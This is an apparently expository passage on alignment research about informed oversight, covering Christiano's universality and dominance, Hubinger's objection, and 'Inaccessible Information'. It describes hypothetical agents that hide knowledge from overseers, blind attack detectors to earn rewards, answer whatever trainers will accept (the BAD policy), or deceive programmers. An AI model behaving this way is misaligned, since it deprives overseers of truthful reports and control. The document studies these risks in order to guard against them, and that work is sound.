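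The decoder can then serve as the explanation. If the agent hands over an exact copy, the overseer can run it on the records to see how much information the records still contain. The developer lets the agent set how much random noise is added to the copy's weights, and so choose how honest to be. The explanation is complete if the agent adds no noise and useless if it adds enough. An experimenter could vary the rewards and measure how much the agent discloses.

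The proposal contains a prediction and a request for feedback, but no results, and Saunders does not appear to have published a run of the experiment. A reader who commented on the forum copy liked it as a feasible test of hidden messages in neural networks, but thought that useful oversight from copies of the decoder would need further advances in transparency. A run could have shown whether an overseer can detect hidden information and what makes an agent disclose it. But because the developer explicitly rewards the agent for hiding information, a run could not have shown how often agents learn to do so without a direct reward.

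### An overseer that shares the agent's computation

Christiano later added notes to his post saying that, by the end of 2016, robustness seemed to have replaced informed oversight as the most serious problem in his plan. A robust agent remains harmless on inputs unlike those in its training, even if it handles them badly. In March 2017 Christiano estimated a chance of perhaps as high as 50 per cent that his basic strategy could produce harmless agents as capable as any trained by reward. He named robustness as the largest technical uncertainty.

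Correct scores do not ensure robustness, because they give the agent no feedback on situations that never arise in training. But developers may still need informed oversight to improve robustness. One way to improve it is adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make the agent behave badly and train it not to. To do this, they have to recognise the bad behaviour. Christiano later described knowing what the agent knows about its action as a prerequisite for both this search and ordinary training by reward.

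Christiano was optimistic about informed oversight because the overseer could share the agent's computation. In iterated amplification, the overseer consists of a human and many copies of an earlier agent. Christiano considered starting each new agent from the weights of the last one, or training a single agent that also serves as the human's assistant. The assistants would then have learned much of what the agent they judge has learned. If the agent had memorised a book, the assistants would have too, and the overseer would not need to search the library for it.

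Sharing A's weights does not give B all the information it needs. In the oracle model, A picks the string z at random during a run, and a copy of A that picks its own string will almost certainly pick a different one. B would also need the record of A's run, which the copy might be able to interpret because it works in the same way as A. Even a copy that has this information may not report it if training has taught A to leave out its sources.

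Christiano saw a further danger in the single-agent version, where the agent helps set its own reward and so could manipulate it to reward more manipulation. He suggested having the human sometimes judge without the agent's help, or sometimes using an older version of the agent as the assistant. Both measures make the overseer's knowledge less like the agent's, which weakens the reason for sharing the computation.

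In November 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* summarised informed oversight as building systems that help explain outcomes. But an overseer needs the agent's actual reasons for choosing an output, and the schemes of 2016 and 2017 gave no assurance that an agent rewarded for explanations would reveal those reasons. When readers asked Christiano why the agent could not simply explain its action, he replied that he knew of no argument that rewarding it for convincing the overseer would produce the right behaviour, even if the agent included an explanation.

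Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still treats informed oversight as a principle that may or may not work in practice. In its example, an overseer asks an AI system about the side effects of a plan. If the system decides to hide them, that decision appears in its internal reasoning. An overseer who can read the reasoning will find the lie, but one who sees only the answer may not.

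## Universality: an overseer that knows whatever the agent knows

Around the start of 2019, Christiano published a revised account of informed oversight. He replaced the plagiarist example with an agent that defends a computer system against attackers. The owner rewards the agent when it looks as if nobody has broken in. The agent therefore searches for actions that will convince the owner of this, such as disabling whatever would have revealed a break-in.

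The owner could record every bit that crosses the network and still miss an attack, because they may not understand what the bits do. Christiano pointed out that a sequence of bits can look innocuous and still cause a great deal of trouble, so the owner learns almost nothing from seeing it.

### Why more computing power is not enough

In iterated amplification, the overseer sees everything the agent sees and has more computing power. In an exchange of comments, a reader asked Christiano why that would not be enough. The reader argued that if the agent proposed an action the overseer did not understand, the overseer could give it a low rating. The agent would then be no better than its overseer, but the next round of amplification would improve them both.

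Christiano replied that some actions work well in practice for reasons that are very hard to discover. An overseer that rejects such an action may understand it several rounds later. By then, the agent will have found better actions that work for even more obscure reasons, so the overseer never catches up. He also doubted that "only accept actions we understand" was a usable rule. Any action has some consequences that the overseer understands and many that it doesn't, and the overseer cannot rule out the ones it hasn't thought of.

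The reader then suggested that the overseer could approve an action because it had worked before. But in the security example, an action that blinds the attack detector appears to have worked every time. Christiano answered that if the overseer accepts the argument "well it worked, didn't it?", the agent may again know something the overseer does not, namely why the action only looked good.

The reader still wanted to know how the agent could come to understand more than an overseer with the same data. Christiano answered that gradient descent adjusts the agent's weights over a very large number of examples and keeps whatever helps the agent act well, which includes a good deal of successful reasoning about the world. The overseer can look for general patterns in the same examples, but it isn't guaranteed to find every pattern that gradient descent built into the agent. The reader had similarly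 guessed that the agent carries a kind of memory of its training that the overseer lacks, and had proposed giving the overseer the training data. Christiano saw access to the data as a reason to think informed oversight might be possible, but he didn't think it solved the problem.

Another participant compared the agent to a lobbyist who gets a bad law past a politician. The reader objected that a lobbyist knows details the politician has never seen and has more time to think, whereas the amplified overseer has both advantages over the agent. The participant conceded that the analogy was imperfect, and was unsure what would happen when the overseer was more powerful than the agent. Christiano said that informed oversight was the step meant to make the overseer more capable "in the stronger sense of knowing every particular thing the agent knows".

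### Reading beliefs off a computation

Christiano tried to define that stronger sense in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). He wanted to capture what it means for a question-answering system, A, to be better informed than any particular simpler computation, C. When he applied the idea to oversight, A was the overseer and C was the agent or the process that trained it. (In the 2016 posts, A had stood for the agent.)

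The definition needs a way to say what the overseer and the agent each believe. Christiano identified the overseer's beliefs by asking it questions. If the overseer is asked whether there are infinitely many twin primes and answers "probably, though it's hard to be sure", that answer is its belief. This method would fail for someone who speaks only Spanish or who lies. But a developer who builds an overseer needs its answers to be usable, so Christiano counted only what the overseer can state.

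The agent may have no way to answer questions, or may answer them falsely. Christiano therefore allowed any reasonable procedure for ascribing beliefs to it, and gave several examples:

- An observer can feed questions to C in some code and treat the outputs as answers, or ask what beliefs would explain those outputs.
- An observer can assume that C is trying to achieve something and ask what it must believe. If a chess program is trying to win, its moves may show that it believes a certain line of play favours black.
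- An observer can ask how C's behaviour depends on the facts. If C outputs 1 when given the number 113,327, and would have output 0 if that number were not prime, then C in some sense knows that it is prime.
- An observer can apply any of these to one part of C, such as the part that decides how to arrange data in memory.

These procedures only define what the overseer must compete with, so nobody has to carry them out. Christiano did not claim that any one of them finds what C "really" believes. An observer might get one set of beliefs by interpreting the chess program as trying to win, and a different set by interpreting it as trying to play like a human. The overseer has to do at least as well as both sets.

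"Reasonable" is the least precise part of the definition, as Christiano acknowledged. His informal test was that the ascription should not itself do the hard work of making the beliefs accurate. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave the example of a program that answers "yes" to every question. It would be unreasonable to say that the program knows Fermat's Last Theorem is true just because it answers "yes" when asked. Including silly ascriptions does little harm, however, because, according to Christiano, an overseer can easily compete with C unless C does real work that makes its beliefs accurate.

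### Dominance

The next step is to compare the two sets of beliefs. No overseer could be more accurate than the agent about every quantity, because true information can make some estimates less accurate. Suppose a football fan thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that tomorrow's match will go ahead, then lowers her estimate to 40 per cent when she learns that heavy rain is forecast. If the match goes ahead anyway, her second estimate was less accurate than her first, even though she was better informed when she made it.

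Christiano instead compared the beliefs from the standpoint of an observer. Write E for the observer's expectations, E₁ for the overseer's and E₂ for those ascribed to the agent. Then E₁ dominates E₂, from the observer's standpoint, if

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ. Here Φ stands for anything the observer might learn about the two sets of beliefs. The left side is what the observer then expects X to be. The right side is what the observer then expects the overseer's estimate of X to be. Dominance requires the observer to adopt the overseer's estimate, whatever he has learned about the two.

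The patient with the suspicious mole can serve as the observer, with X equal to 1 if the mole is cancerous and 0 if it is not. Her dermatologist puts the chance of cancer at 2 per cent, while an app trained on photographs of moles puts it at 60 per cent. If the dermatologist dominates the app from the patient's standpoint, then on hearing both figures she should believe 2 per cent, without moving even slightly towards the app's estimate.

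But the patient may suspect that the app has picked up a pattern in its photographs that no dermatologist knows about. On hearing the figure of 60 per cent, she might raise her own estimate to 15 per cent. The dermatologist then does not dominate the app, even if the dermatologist knows far more medicine and is right about this mole. An overseer dominates an agent only if the observer believes the overseer has already taken into account everything useful in the agent's beliefs.

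If the observer learns nothing about the two sets of beliefs, the equation reduces to E[X] = E[E₁[X]]. This has the same form as the law of iterated expectations, which Christiano had relied on earlier when he asked what an adequate overseer must know. Dominance is much more demanding because the equation must hold whatever the observer learns about the two sets of beliefs, including that they disagree, disagree widely, or disagree only about moles.

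The technical restriction to "nice" properties roughly means that the observer learns only finitely many of the numbers in the two sets of beliefs, and each only approximately. Without a limit like this, the definition could run into paradoxes. For example, let X be 1 if the overseer gives X a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise. An observer who learns the overseer's exact probability can then work out that it is wrong, whatever it is. Christiano thought this restriction was roughly right, but was not sure of its exact form.

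Dominance also depends on how a system arrives at its beliefs. An observer can trust a program that calculates its answers, but not one that gives the same answers because its author guessed them and wrote them in.

### A different overseer for each computation

No single overseer can dominate every computation, because there are always more complex computations with more sophisticated beliefs. Christiano therefore defined a family of overseers, with one overseer A[C] for each computation C. The family is ascription universal if, for every C, the stated beliefs of A[C] dominate every set of beliefs that a reasonable procedure ascribes to C. He wanted A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C. He modeled this on the universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine's program with only a modest slowdown.

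In what Christiano called the idealized case, A[C] depends only on C's complexity. For example, a debate between perfect players might dominate any computation below a certain complexity, and longer debates might dominate more complex ones. In the practical case, the overseer can also use C as a hint. If C is the training of a neural network, the debaters might share the network's weights and activations throughout training.

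Shah explained why an overseer needs less computation when the players are perfect. Suppose the question is whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and one system has thought about mathematical theorems, another about neural networks and a third about how democracies respond. A perfect player can pick out the most important consideration without using any computation, so the overseer needs little more computation than the system that thought of it, and does not need the knowledge of all three. The overseer must still put that system's conclusion into plain English, which may be difficult if the system stores its knowledge in an unfamiliar form.

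Real training doesn't produce perfect players, so the practical version also raises the question of whether shared weights or tools for inspecting a network can compensate for their imperfections. Christiano thought none of the practical versions he listed would plausibly be universal without some additional mechanism. He also didn't expect a practical version to be universal unless its idealized counterpart was. He concentrated on the idealized versions to understand what universality requires without having to consider algorithmic difficulties.

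### From dominance to informed oversight

Suppose an overseer dominates the agent from our standpoint. Let U(a) be the true value of an action a, and let the overseer reward each action with its own estimate of that value, E₁[U(a)]. The agent has learned in training to take the action with the higher reward, and it chooses action a₁ over action a₂.

1. From the agent's choice, we learn that E₁[U(a₁)] is greater than E₁[U(a₂)]. This is a fact about the overseer's beliefs, so it can be part of Φ, along with anything else we learn about what the overseer and the agent believe.
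2. Let X be the difference in value, U(a₁) − U(a₂). By dominance, E[X | Φ] = E[E₁[X] | Φ].
3. The right side is positive, because the overseer considers a₁ the better action. The left side must then be positive too, so we also expect a₁ to be better than a₂.

The conclusion holds even if Φ includes what the agent knows. Suppose the agent can install one of two security patches. The overseer values the first at 0.7 and the second at 0.5, so the agent installs the first. We then learn that the agent believes the first patch opens a back door, which would make it worth only 0.1. If this changes our minds about the patch, the overseer did not dominate the agent. A dominating overseer would already have accounted for the back door and valued the first patch at about 0.1, so the agent would have installed the second.

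The same test shows what went wrong in the 2016 oracle model. The overseer gives a reward of 1 to an output that the agent produced by cheating, but anyone who learned that the agent had computed it from the hidden string z would value it at 0. The overseer therefore does not dominate the agent, however many more queries it can make.

The derivation rests on several assumptions:

- The overseer rewards each action with its honest estimate of the action's value.
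- Training succeeds, so that the agent really does take the action with the higher reward. Reinforcement learning does not guarantee this.
- The agent faces the same kinds of situation in use as in training. Shah described an agent that behaves well until it sees that someone has factored RSA-2048, a number that is the product of two very large primes. It would earn full rewards throughout training, and Christiano treated such cases separately, under the heading of worst-case guarantees.
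- The comparison covers the whole process that produced the agent. If a developer searches through a great many agents, one of them may fool the overseer by chance, so the overseer must dominate the search as well.
- The observer's beliefs are our own. The result concerns what we should expect, and the action may still turn out badly.

Under these assumptions, the derivation shows that universality would solve informed oversight. Shah considered this the most convincing application of universality. But the derivation does not show how to build a universal overseer, or that one is possible.

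### Why HCH might be universal

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano gave informal reasons for thinking that HCH, the idealized tree of humans, might be universal. He focused on computations that resemble machine learning, which search for a program f that correctly answers a set of past questions and then use f to answer new ones. If f has a good record, the overseer has some reason to trust what it implies about the new cases, so the overseer cannot ignore f just because it is hard to understand.

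Some programs of this kind pose no difficulty. Christiano thought linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, probably doesn't know anything that its user doesn't. The problem arises when a program's success suggests that it has captured facts beyond the predictions anyone can check. He described how HCH might recover such facts from three kinds of program.

The easiest kind reasons by deduction. To predict the outcome of poker games, f might combine the rules with an axiom such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". HCH can follow the same steps and check how well the axiom explains past games. As an invented example, suppose HCH starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the axiom is true. If each of ten games is twice as likely if the axiom is true as if it is false, the odds become 1,024 to 99, or about 91 per cent. HCH can then adopt the axiom and follow f's deductions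 to the same conclusions.

A second kind of program runs a physical model. Suppose f simulates, atom by atom, a room containing Alice and Bob. HCH can confirm that the simulation's laws of motion are accurate the same way it confirmed the axiom about Bob's eyes. But the simulation contains only the positions and velocities of atoms, with no labels such as "Bob" or "is lying". If a reasonable procedure would ascribe beliefs about Bob to the simulation, HCH has to extract them.

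HCH needs what Christiano called a bridging hypothesis, a proposed rule that connects the model's low-level terms with the high-level terms people use. For example, a rule might specify which arrangements of atoms count as Bob holding a pair of kings. HCH can test the rule against games in which it knows what Bob held. Researchers call the general problem of matching an AI's concepts to human ones ontology identification. Christiano hoped that finding the right rule would not be much harder than finding the model in the first place, because a model that explains many high-level facts must already contain part of the connection.

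The third kind of program reasons in a way that no human does. In Christiano's example, f answers yes-or-no questions such as whether the stock market will rise today. It fills in a square table of numbers, in which each row and column stands for a proposition about the world. The table must obey the rules that would hold if the number in row i and column j were the probability that propositions i and j are both true. For example, if i and j together imply proposition k, the number for i and j cannot exceed the number for i and k. Many tables obey all the rules, and f picks the one with the largest determinant, a single number calculated from the whole table. It then reads its forecast from one corner of that table.

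This can give sensible answers. In the smallest case, the table has one row for the question and one for a fact known to be true. If p is the probability that the answer is yes, the rules leave only p undecided, and the determinant is p(1 − p). This is largest when p is one half, a reasonable forecast for someone who knows nothing relevant.

A larger table would contain many numbers besides the forecast. One of them might be the probability that a certain bank will fail, but its row has no label. HCH again needs a bridging hypothesis, which here assigns a proposition to each row, and a reason to believe the numbers. There is a mathematical argument for the method, but Christiano did not want HCH to depend on finding it. The argument might be harder to find than f and, once explained, much longer, and other successful methods may have no such argument.

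Christiano suggested that HCH could instead compare two explanations of f's success. The first is that reading the table in a certain way just happens to produce good forecasts. The second is that the table really is about the propositions assigned to its rows, and that the true probabilities tend to form a table with a large determinant. The second explains both the rules that the table obeys and the accuracy of the forecasts. If that makes it simpler overall, HCH should favour it and believe the other numbers in the table too. Christiano called this discussion "pretty speculative".

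We can't tell from a good record alone which explanation is right. In another exchange, Christiano discussed the example of someone with the intuition of the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. Suppose we check many of his claims against proofs and all of them are correct, but he also makes claims we can't check. "His claims are true" and "his claims are true whenever we can check them" fit the record equally well. Christiano thought we could trust the unchecked claims if the first hypothesis was more probable to begin with. A reader worried that the second might keep a probability of almost 50 per cent, which would be dangerous for a scheme that relies on such judgements many times. Christiano asked where the figure came from, and replied that the second hypothesis was probably not catastrophic unless the source of the claims was working to make the system fail. A source might do that by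 telling the truth to win trust that it could later exploit. To dominate such a source, the overseer has to know about the plan, which it can't learn from the source's correct answers.

Christiano was more hopeful about agents that invent new methods of reasoning. If f designs a new method g and has good reasons to expect it to work, an overseer that dominates f will know those reasons and can use them as a starting point for dominating g. He was much more worried about methods that nobody designed and that "just work".

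### Objections to the definition

Dominance is defined relative to an observer, so an overseer may be universal from one person's standpoint but not from another's. The overseer has to know every fact the observer knows. A debate that Alice judges cannot be universal from Christiano's standpoint unless he believes that Alice knows everything he does. He did not consider this a fatal problem. For example, Google's engineers could conclude that their AI serves its users well while users with different beliefs disagreed, but he thought the same was true of any product.

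A commenter proposed a weaker condition: once the observer has heard the overseer's estimate of X, nothing else about the two sets of beliefs should change his mind about X. This would excuse the overseer from knowing, say, a random number that the observer has just thought of. Christiano answered with an abstract counterexample, which can be illustrated with two boxes of coins. The overseer knows that the first box holds 10 coins and the second holds 90, but not which box a coin toss has selected. The observer knows only that the toss selected the second box. If X is the number of coins in the selected box, the overseer's estimate is 50. An observer who also learns what the overseer believes about each box will conclude that X is 90, so the weaker condition fails here too.

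The dependence on an observer causes more trouble for HCH. Christiano did not think HCH would be universal if its humans had to read arbitrary inputs, because some inputs could make them behave badly, so he wanted to limit each person to a smaller, safer set. But people who can't read long documents, for example, lose whatever they know only from reading them. The resulting tree might be universal only from the standpoint of someone who knows less than we do. A reader asked why anyone should trust that standpoint. Christiano replied that people should be fairly reassured if they would expect good results from an AI when they didn't know much chemistry, even though the AI might cause a chemical accident that a chemist would have foreseen. He agreed that needing this argument was a sign that the definition was deficient. A better definition would probably need an account of justified belief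 that does not refer to any observer. He noted that philosophers had worked on very similar problems but had not made enough progress for his purposes.

Another commenter, who had previously argued that an agent's preferences cannot in general be deduced from its behaviour, objected that its beliefs cannot be either. A chess program that gives away its queen may want to win and wrongly believe that the sacrifice is sound, or it may want to lose and understand the position. Christiano's definition partly avoids this objection by requiring the overseer to dominate the beliefs ascribed under both interpretations, so nobody has to choose between them. But someone still has to decide which interpretations count as reasonable. Admitting too few may leave out some of the agent's knowledge, while admitting too many makes the standard impossible for any overseer to meet. For example, if an interpretation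 credited C with every logical consequence of what it knows, the overseer would have to know all the mathematics that follows from a few axioms.

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, showed in *Nuances with ascription universality* (2019) how an agent's knowledge can become hidden from inspection while its behaviour stays the same. Suppose a system that plans to deceive its programmers is replaced by a table listing what it would do in every possible situation. The table produces the same deceptive actions but does no planning, so an inspection of its workings finds no deceptive beliefs. No real system would be a table of that size, but training can have a similar effect when the training process finds a harmful strategy and the trained network merely carries it out. Hubinger thought this could happen in the distillation step of iterated amplification.

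Christiano agreed that the difficulty lay in the process that produced the table. He replied that an overseer can easily dominate the table itself, but that it may be hard to dominate this process, which is what matters. The objection therefore changes what the overseer must know more than it refutes the definition. It also makes the task larger, because even if researchers could read everything in a finished network, they might not be able to read everything that happened during its training by gradient descent.

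Hubinger had described universality slightly differently, as a form of honesty. In his version, a system's stated beliefs must contain as much information as any other way of ascribing beliefs to that system. Christiano's version compares the system with every other computation that is simple enough. Christiano said Hubinger's approach was probably better in the long run, though harder to use in the arguments Christiano wanted to make.

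Shah pointed out a more basic weakness. The definition requires only that we trust the overseer, and we might trust it for bad reasons. If perfect players search for the argument that a human will find most convincing, they may find a false one. A person who believed it would defer to the overseer no matter what he learned about the agent's beliefs, and the equation for dominance would hold. Shah believed that Christiano hoped to prevent this by limiting what each human reads and having HCH filter out malicious reasoning within itself.

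Christiano's general defence of the subjective standard was that people work on AI safety because they have arguments for expecting something bad to happen, so a technique that defeats those arguments has dealt with the problem that motivated them. The standard also requires more than failing to notice any danger, since our trust has to survive anything we might learn about what the overseer and the agent believe. This is a reasonable reply to the complaint that universality proves nothing about the world. It is less effective against Shah's point, because learning more about those beliefs does not help someone who judges arguments badly. To rule that out, we would need some reason to trust the overseer's arguments other than that they persuade us.

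### How universality changed the 2016 problem

Universality kept the basic setup from 2016 and the idea that the overseer must know whatever the agent knows. In 2016 this idea was clear only for simple cases, such as knowing the name of a book or an 80-bit string. The concepts of ascription and dominance extended it to a network that has learned patterns from its training data without expressing them in words.

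Christiano had earlier assumed only that the overseer was smarter than the agent. His new definition was more explicit about how much the overseer has to know, and gave a condition that would be enough, at least under the assumptions of the derivation. He also extended the condition from one agent to every computation up to a given complexity, including the training process and any reasoning that might develop among the humans in HCH.

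Christiano gave up an objective standard. In March 2016 he asked for an agent that maximises the true value U to the best of its ability, whether or not anyone can tell that it does. In 2019 he concluded only that we should expect the agent's choice to be the better one. He also stopped treating the agent's own report as the likely source of the missing knowledge. A universal overseer could get that knowledge from the training data, from shared weights or by inspecting the network, and the definition does not favour any of these.

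A 2025 restatement is closer to the older wording. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, developers could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the AI "knew" when it produced its outputs and always correctly endorsed those outputs. Universality, by contrast, requires an observer to trust the overseer, and does not guarantee that the overseer's endorsements are correct. Research on what the paper calls amplified oversight also has the narrower aim of achieving informed oversight for a single input and the AI's response to it. This aim leaves out the training process, which both Christiano and Hubinger thought the overseer would have to understand.

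## Inaccessible information: the 2020 restatement

Universality described how much an overseer would have to know, but gave no method for eliciting a trained model's knowledge. In the post *Inaccessible Information*, published on 3 June, Christiano (2020) asked which parts of a model's knowledge its trainers can access, and what happens if they cannot access the rest.

"Inaccessible Information" begins with a model that predicts what a woman called Alice will say next. The developers can train it easily because they can compare each prediction with what Alice then says. To predict her well, the model may build a detailed picture of what she is thinking. But if the developers ask it "What is Alice thinking?", they have nothing to compare the answer with. They can ask what she would say if someone offered her a job abroad, and guess at her thoughts from that, much as they would with Alice herself.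 This gives them more predictions of her speech, but no access to the model's picture of her thoughts.

### Checking and transfer

Christiano called information accessible if trainers can get it in one of two ways. The simpler way is to check it, using other accessible information where necessary. Trainers can check a claim about what Alice will do by waiting to see. They can also check what she would do under some condition by running a randomized experiment, if they can create the condition. They cannot check what she would have done if she had grown up in another country. How checkable a claim is varies, but for simplicity Christiano asked only whether trainers could check it even once during training.

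Information can also be accessible through transfer. If the trainers can check X, and the simplest model that gives them X also gives them Y, then Y counts as accessible too. For example, a model that predicts the next minute, hour and day may also predict the next year. If the simplest way to predict tomorrow were a complete physical simulation, the developers could run the simulation for longer. Christiano found this kind of transfer "dicey" and did not know whether long-term predictions were accessible.

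Accessible information is then the smallest set closed under checking and transfer. In other words, start with whatever the trainers can check unaided, add whatever they can check with its help and whatever transfers from it, and repeat until nothing new comes in. Everything left outside is inaccessible. Christiano suggested a number of pairs, including these:

| Probably accessible | Possibly inaccessible |
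|---|---|
| What will Alice say? | What is she thinking? |
| What does my bank statement show? | How much money do I really have? |
| Am I coughing? | What is my immune system doing? |
| What is on my computer screen? | Does an intruder control my computer? |
| Will this machine break tomorrow? | Does one of its parts have hidden damage? |
| Is this argument convincing? | Is it correct? |

Transfer is unlikely to help with Alice's thoughts. The model that predicts her speech has computed nearly everything needed to describe them, but it represents them as internal numbers and outputs only her next sentence. Turning those numbers into a description takes extra machinery, which Christiano called the "last mile". The simplest predictor lacks that machinery because it would make the model larger without improving its predictions.

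A person can have good reason to believe a scientific theory and still be unable to prove it to an outsider. The only evidence may be that the theory's predictions keep coming true, and its claims about the mass of the Higgs boson mean nothing to someone who doesn't know the theory. Christiano was not worried about science, because its hypotheses are usually very simple. He was much more worried about intuition, such as a programmer's sense that some code will be hard to maintain. She can say little to justify it except that she developed it over many years and it is usually right. A large network may contain a lot of this kind of knowledge, which is close to what he had feared in 2019 from methods that nobody designed and that just work.

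### M, M* and BAD

The developers might still try to train the model to report such things. Christiano compared three models they could end up with.

- M reports only accessible facts. It predicts what Alice will say, and has nothing useful to offer about whether she is happy.
- M* uses all of M's machinery and adds the last mile, so that it translates M's picture of Alice into words and reports it truthfully.
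- BAD, which he also called the instrumental policy, replaces every question with another one: which answer will the person training me like best?

M* is more complex than M, so training will not produce it unless M scores worse. The trainers can easily make M score worse by requiring plausible and consistent answers about Alice's happiness. M will fail this test because inventing a credible story also takes extra complexity. However, BAD passes the same test.

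1. The trainers score an answer y to a question x with a loss, L(x, y), where a lower number is better. They can observe the loss, so it is accessible.
2. M predicts accessible facts, so M's machinery can predict the loss of any proposed answer.
3. BAD uses this machinery to pick the answer with the lowest predicted loss. If the predictions are good, no model can do better, and this includes M*.

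Some invented numbers show how the three compare. A trainer asks 1,000 questions and can check the answers to 900 of them. She gives one point for each answer she accepts. She rejects the true answer to five of the other 100 questions because it sounds wrong to her.

| Model | Points on 900 checkable questions | Points on 100 uncheckable questions | What it adds to M |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 900 | 0 | nothing |
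| M* | 900 | 95 | a translation of everything M knows into words |
| BAD | 900 | 100 | one substitution of questions |

BAD answers the first 900 questions truthfully because true answers score points there, so the trainer could test it on those questions for years without finding a false answer. If she works on her judgement until the truth never sounds wrong to her, M* also scores 1,000 points. A tie is the best she can achieve with the score, so which model she gets depends on what else the training process favours. If it favours simple models, BAD has the advantage, because it only has to describe the substitution, while M* needs a translation that covers everything from Alice's moods to hidden damage in a machine.

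If a weak model understands its trainer so poorly that it misjudges what she will accept on a fifth of the questions, BAD gets about 800 points and M* easily beats it. The gap closes as the model learns more about people and about how its own training works. Christiano expected BAD to do at least as well as M* by the time models reached human level. He acknowledged that consistency checks complicate matters and that humans are not very good at lying, but he thought the basic argument was solid.

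Christiano saw one possible weakness in BAD. It has to compute what is true and then what to say, while an honest model could stop after the first step, so BAD may take more computation to run even though it is shorter to describe. A commenter doubted that honesty would save much computation, because an honest model also has to select among many true statements and set how much detail and context to give, which requires some idea of what its questioner wants to hear. Developers also cannot simply switch from favouring simple models to favouring those that need less computation, because a preference for simplicity is part of what makes models generalize well. Christiano thought the difference in computation might help in combination with something else, such as using an earlier version of the model to check the next one, or a crude understanding of what a model is doing inside. He had no worked-out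 method, and the training proposals of the next year were attempts to find one.

BAD also complicates the definition of accessibility. A reader asked why anything should count as accessible through transfer, since the simplest model that answers the checkable questions might be BAD, whose other answers could be false. Christiano replied that he meant transfer to the *correct* answer. A model that outputs 100 kilograms for Neptune's weight does not make that weight accessible.

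He then offered a version that he called more formal but less correct. It treats each question as a function f that takes a possible world and returns an answer. A new question f* is accessible if trainers can check a claimed answer to it using other accessible answers. It is also accessible if there is some way R of encoding questions, and some input r*, such that the simplest function that takes R(f) to the true answer of f, for every accessible f, also takes r* to the true answer of f*. The reader still objected that even if a model transfers correctly, its trainers cannot distinguish this from incorrect transfer, so they have no reason to rely on its answers. This seems right, and it limits the definition's usefulness, because the definition sorts facts by what training would produce, which the trainers cannot see.

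Other readers questioned the examples. One suspected that there may be no single fact about what Alice is "really" thinking, so there would be nothing to extract and an AI should give a relevant and useful answer. That is a fair point about thoughts, but it applies less to an intruder in a computer or a crack in a machine part. Another reader thought it was almost cheating to give examples at all, because people cannot name information that does not fit human ways of understanding the world. On this view, the cases in the table are the easy ones.

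### When inaccessible information becomes dangerous

A model that knows more than it can report might be merely a missed opportunity. Christiano argued that it becomes a danger when three things are true:

1. People care about inaccessible facts.
2. Those who can't use such facts lose out to those who can.
3. Some AI systems can use them to gain influence for purposes of their own.

On the first, Christiano pointed out that people want things to actually go well, not just to see smiling faces on a camera. They care about what happens inside other people's heads, and about places and times too distant to check. They also want to reach the right moral conclusions, rather than merely believe they have. Someone who cared only about living a long time, and could measure it, could ask an AI which actions would lead to that and take them. But he doubted that anyone could find a measurable quantity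 that captures everything people want.

People might try to postpone the problem by having AI keep them safe and build up their resources, then deciding later how to use those resources. But they would still have to know whether they would be in a good position next year, so the second condition applies here. Christiano asked his readers to imagine a company run entirely by A/B tests, trying two versions of something on different customers and keeping whichever performs better on the chosen metrics. Even though each decision passed its test, the company would use up everything it did not measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, and it would lose its customers' goodwill, do no useful research, become unable to hire anyone, and get into trouble with regulators.

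He feared that people who base their decisions on what they can check would meet the same fate when competing with AI systems that take the whole situation into account. Even money in the bank is a poor guide, because a person can directly check only the statement, while what matters is who controls the account and what would happen if she tried to spend from it. A rival can exploit this by offering her deals with a visible gain but a hidden harm, such as a leaked secret or an offended ally.

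The third condition requires only that some long-term goal be accessible and that influence help achieve it. In Christiano's words, "danger just requires anything to be accessible". A model that learns to pursue total reward over the next 50 minutes might go on to pursue total reward over the next 50 years, or it might generalize less neatly, to some quantity that is natural in its internal representation. For people to use AI well, however, the accessible quantity has to be how well things are going for them.

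The post's argument bears on his standard of competitiveness. Suppose that for every plan an AI could use to fill the world with paperclips, there is an equally effective plan that would leave humans flourishing. The second plan is no help if people cannot recognise it, while an AI can recognise the first by counting paperclips.

Rohin Shah was less sure that the asymmetry holds. In the Alignment Newsletter, he wrote that the idea was important but deceptively hard to reason about. He often thought of solving alignment by approximating what a human would say after thinking for a very long time. This relies on human reasoning transferring well from short periods to long ones, and he thought it reasonably likely that AI reasoning would transfer too. If so, the information would be accessible, and the main danger would be an AI that applies its reasoning to the wrong goal.

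One reviewer of the post was more pessimistic than Christiano. Amplification draws on what a human would conclude after some amount of thought, and debate on what would convince a judge. Both are stand-ins for what people want to know, which is how to achieve their goals. A system that maximises paperclips can apply everything it knows directly to making them, so a safe system is at a disadvantage because it relies on human judgement. Christiano hoped to remove this disadvantage by unlocking the inaccessible information. The reviewer thought a trade-off between safety and performance was probably unavoidable, and that any method of unlocking the information would create a new vulnerability or reduce performance elsewhere. The reviewer hoped instead for a period in which aligned superhuman systems are in use and dangerous ones are not, long enough to build a defence. The trade-off is unproven,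 but if it exists, safe systems cannot be competitive in the sense Christiano wanted, and safety depends on keeping dangerous systems out of use for a while.

### Doubts about amplification and debate

Christiano had spent several years on amplification and debate, but he now wrote that he did not find either very plausible as a full solution on its own. Eventually, a trained model would need some knowledge that no tree of humans and assistants produces. The distilled model would never get that knowledge, so it would be at a disadvantage against a competitor's model that had learned it by training directly on results.

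When a reader asked for examples, Christiano imagined asking an amplified system which action would best position the user to flourish over the long term. The answer depends on which technologies are valuable, what the political situation is, and whether somebody is manipulating the user. Those judgments may in turn depend on features inside a model that are supported only by trial and error, so nobody can check them and nothing else transfers to them.

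The same reader asked whether Christiano had become more pessimistic. He said he had not, about amplification or alignment overall, and that the post was part of an effort to identify the hard cases. Amplification still addressed some obvious gaps between people and the systems they train, such as speed and experience, and he considered it by far the best concrete strategy available. He also thought that no other approach had made progress on inaccessible information, at least in theory, which made inaccessible information a candidate for the "hard core" of the whole alignment problem.

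### Obfuscated arguments

Experiments on debate soon revealed a more concrete obstacle. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates in which both the debaters and the judges were people. The debaters argued over physics problems, such as ones about an iceberg, a train on a circular track, and a ball on a string. The judges had to be careful thinkers who could not solve the problems themselves, so Barnes and Christiano accepted only people who got all five questions right on a critical reasoning test and at least one wrong on an easy physics quiz.

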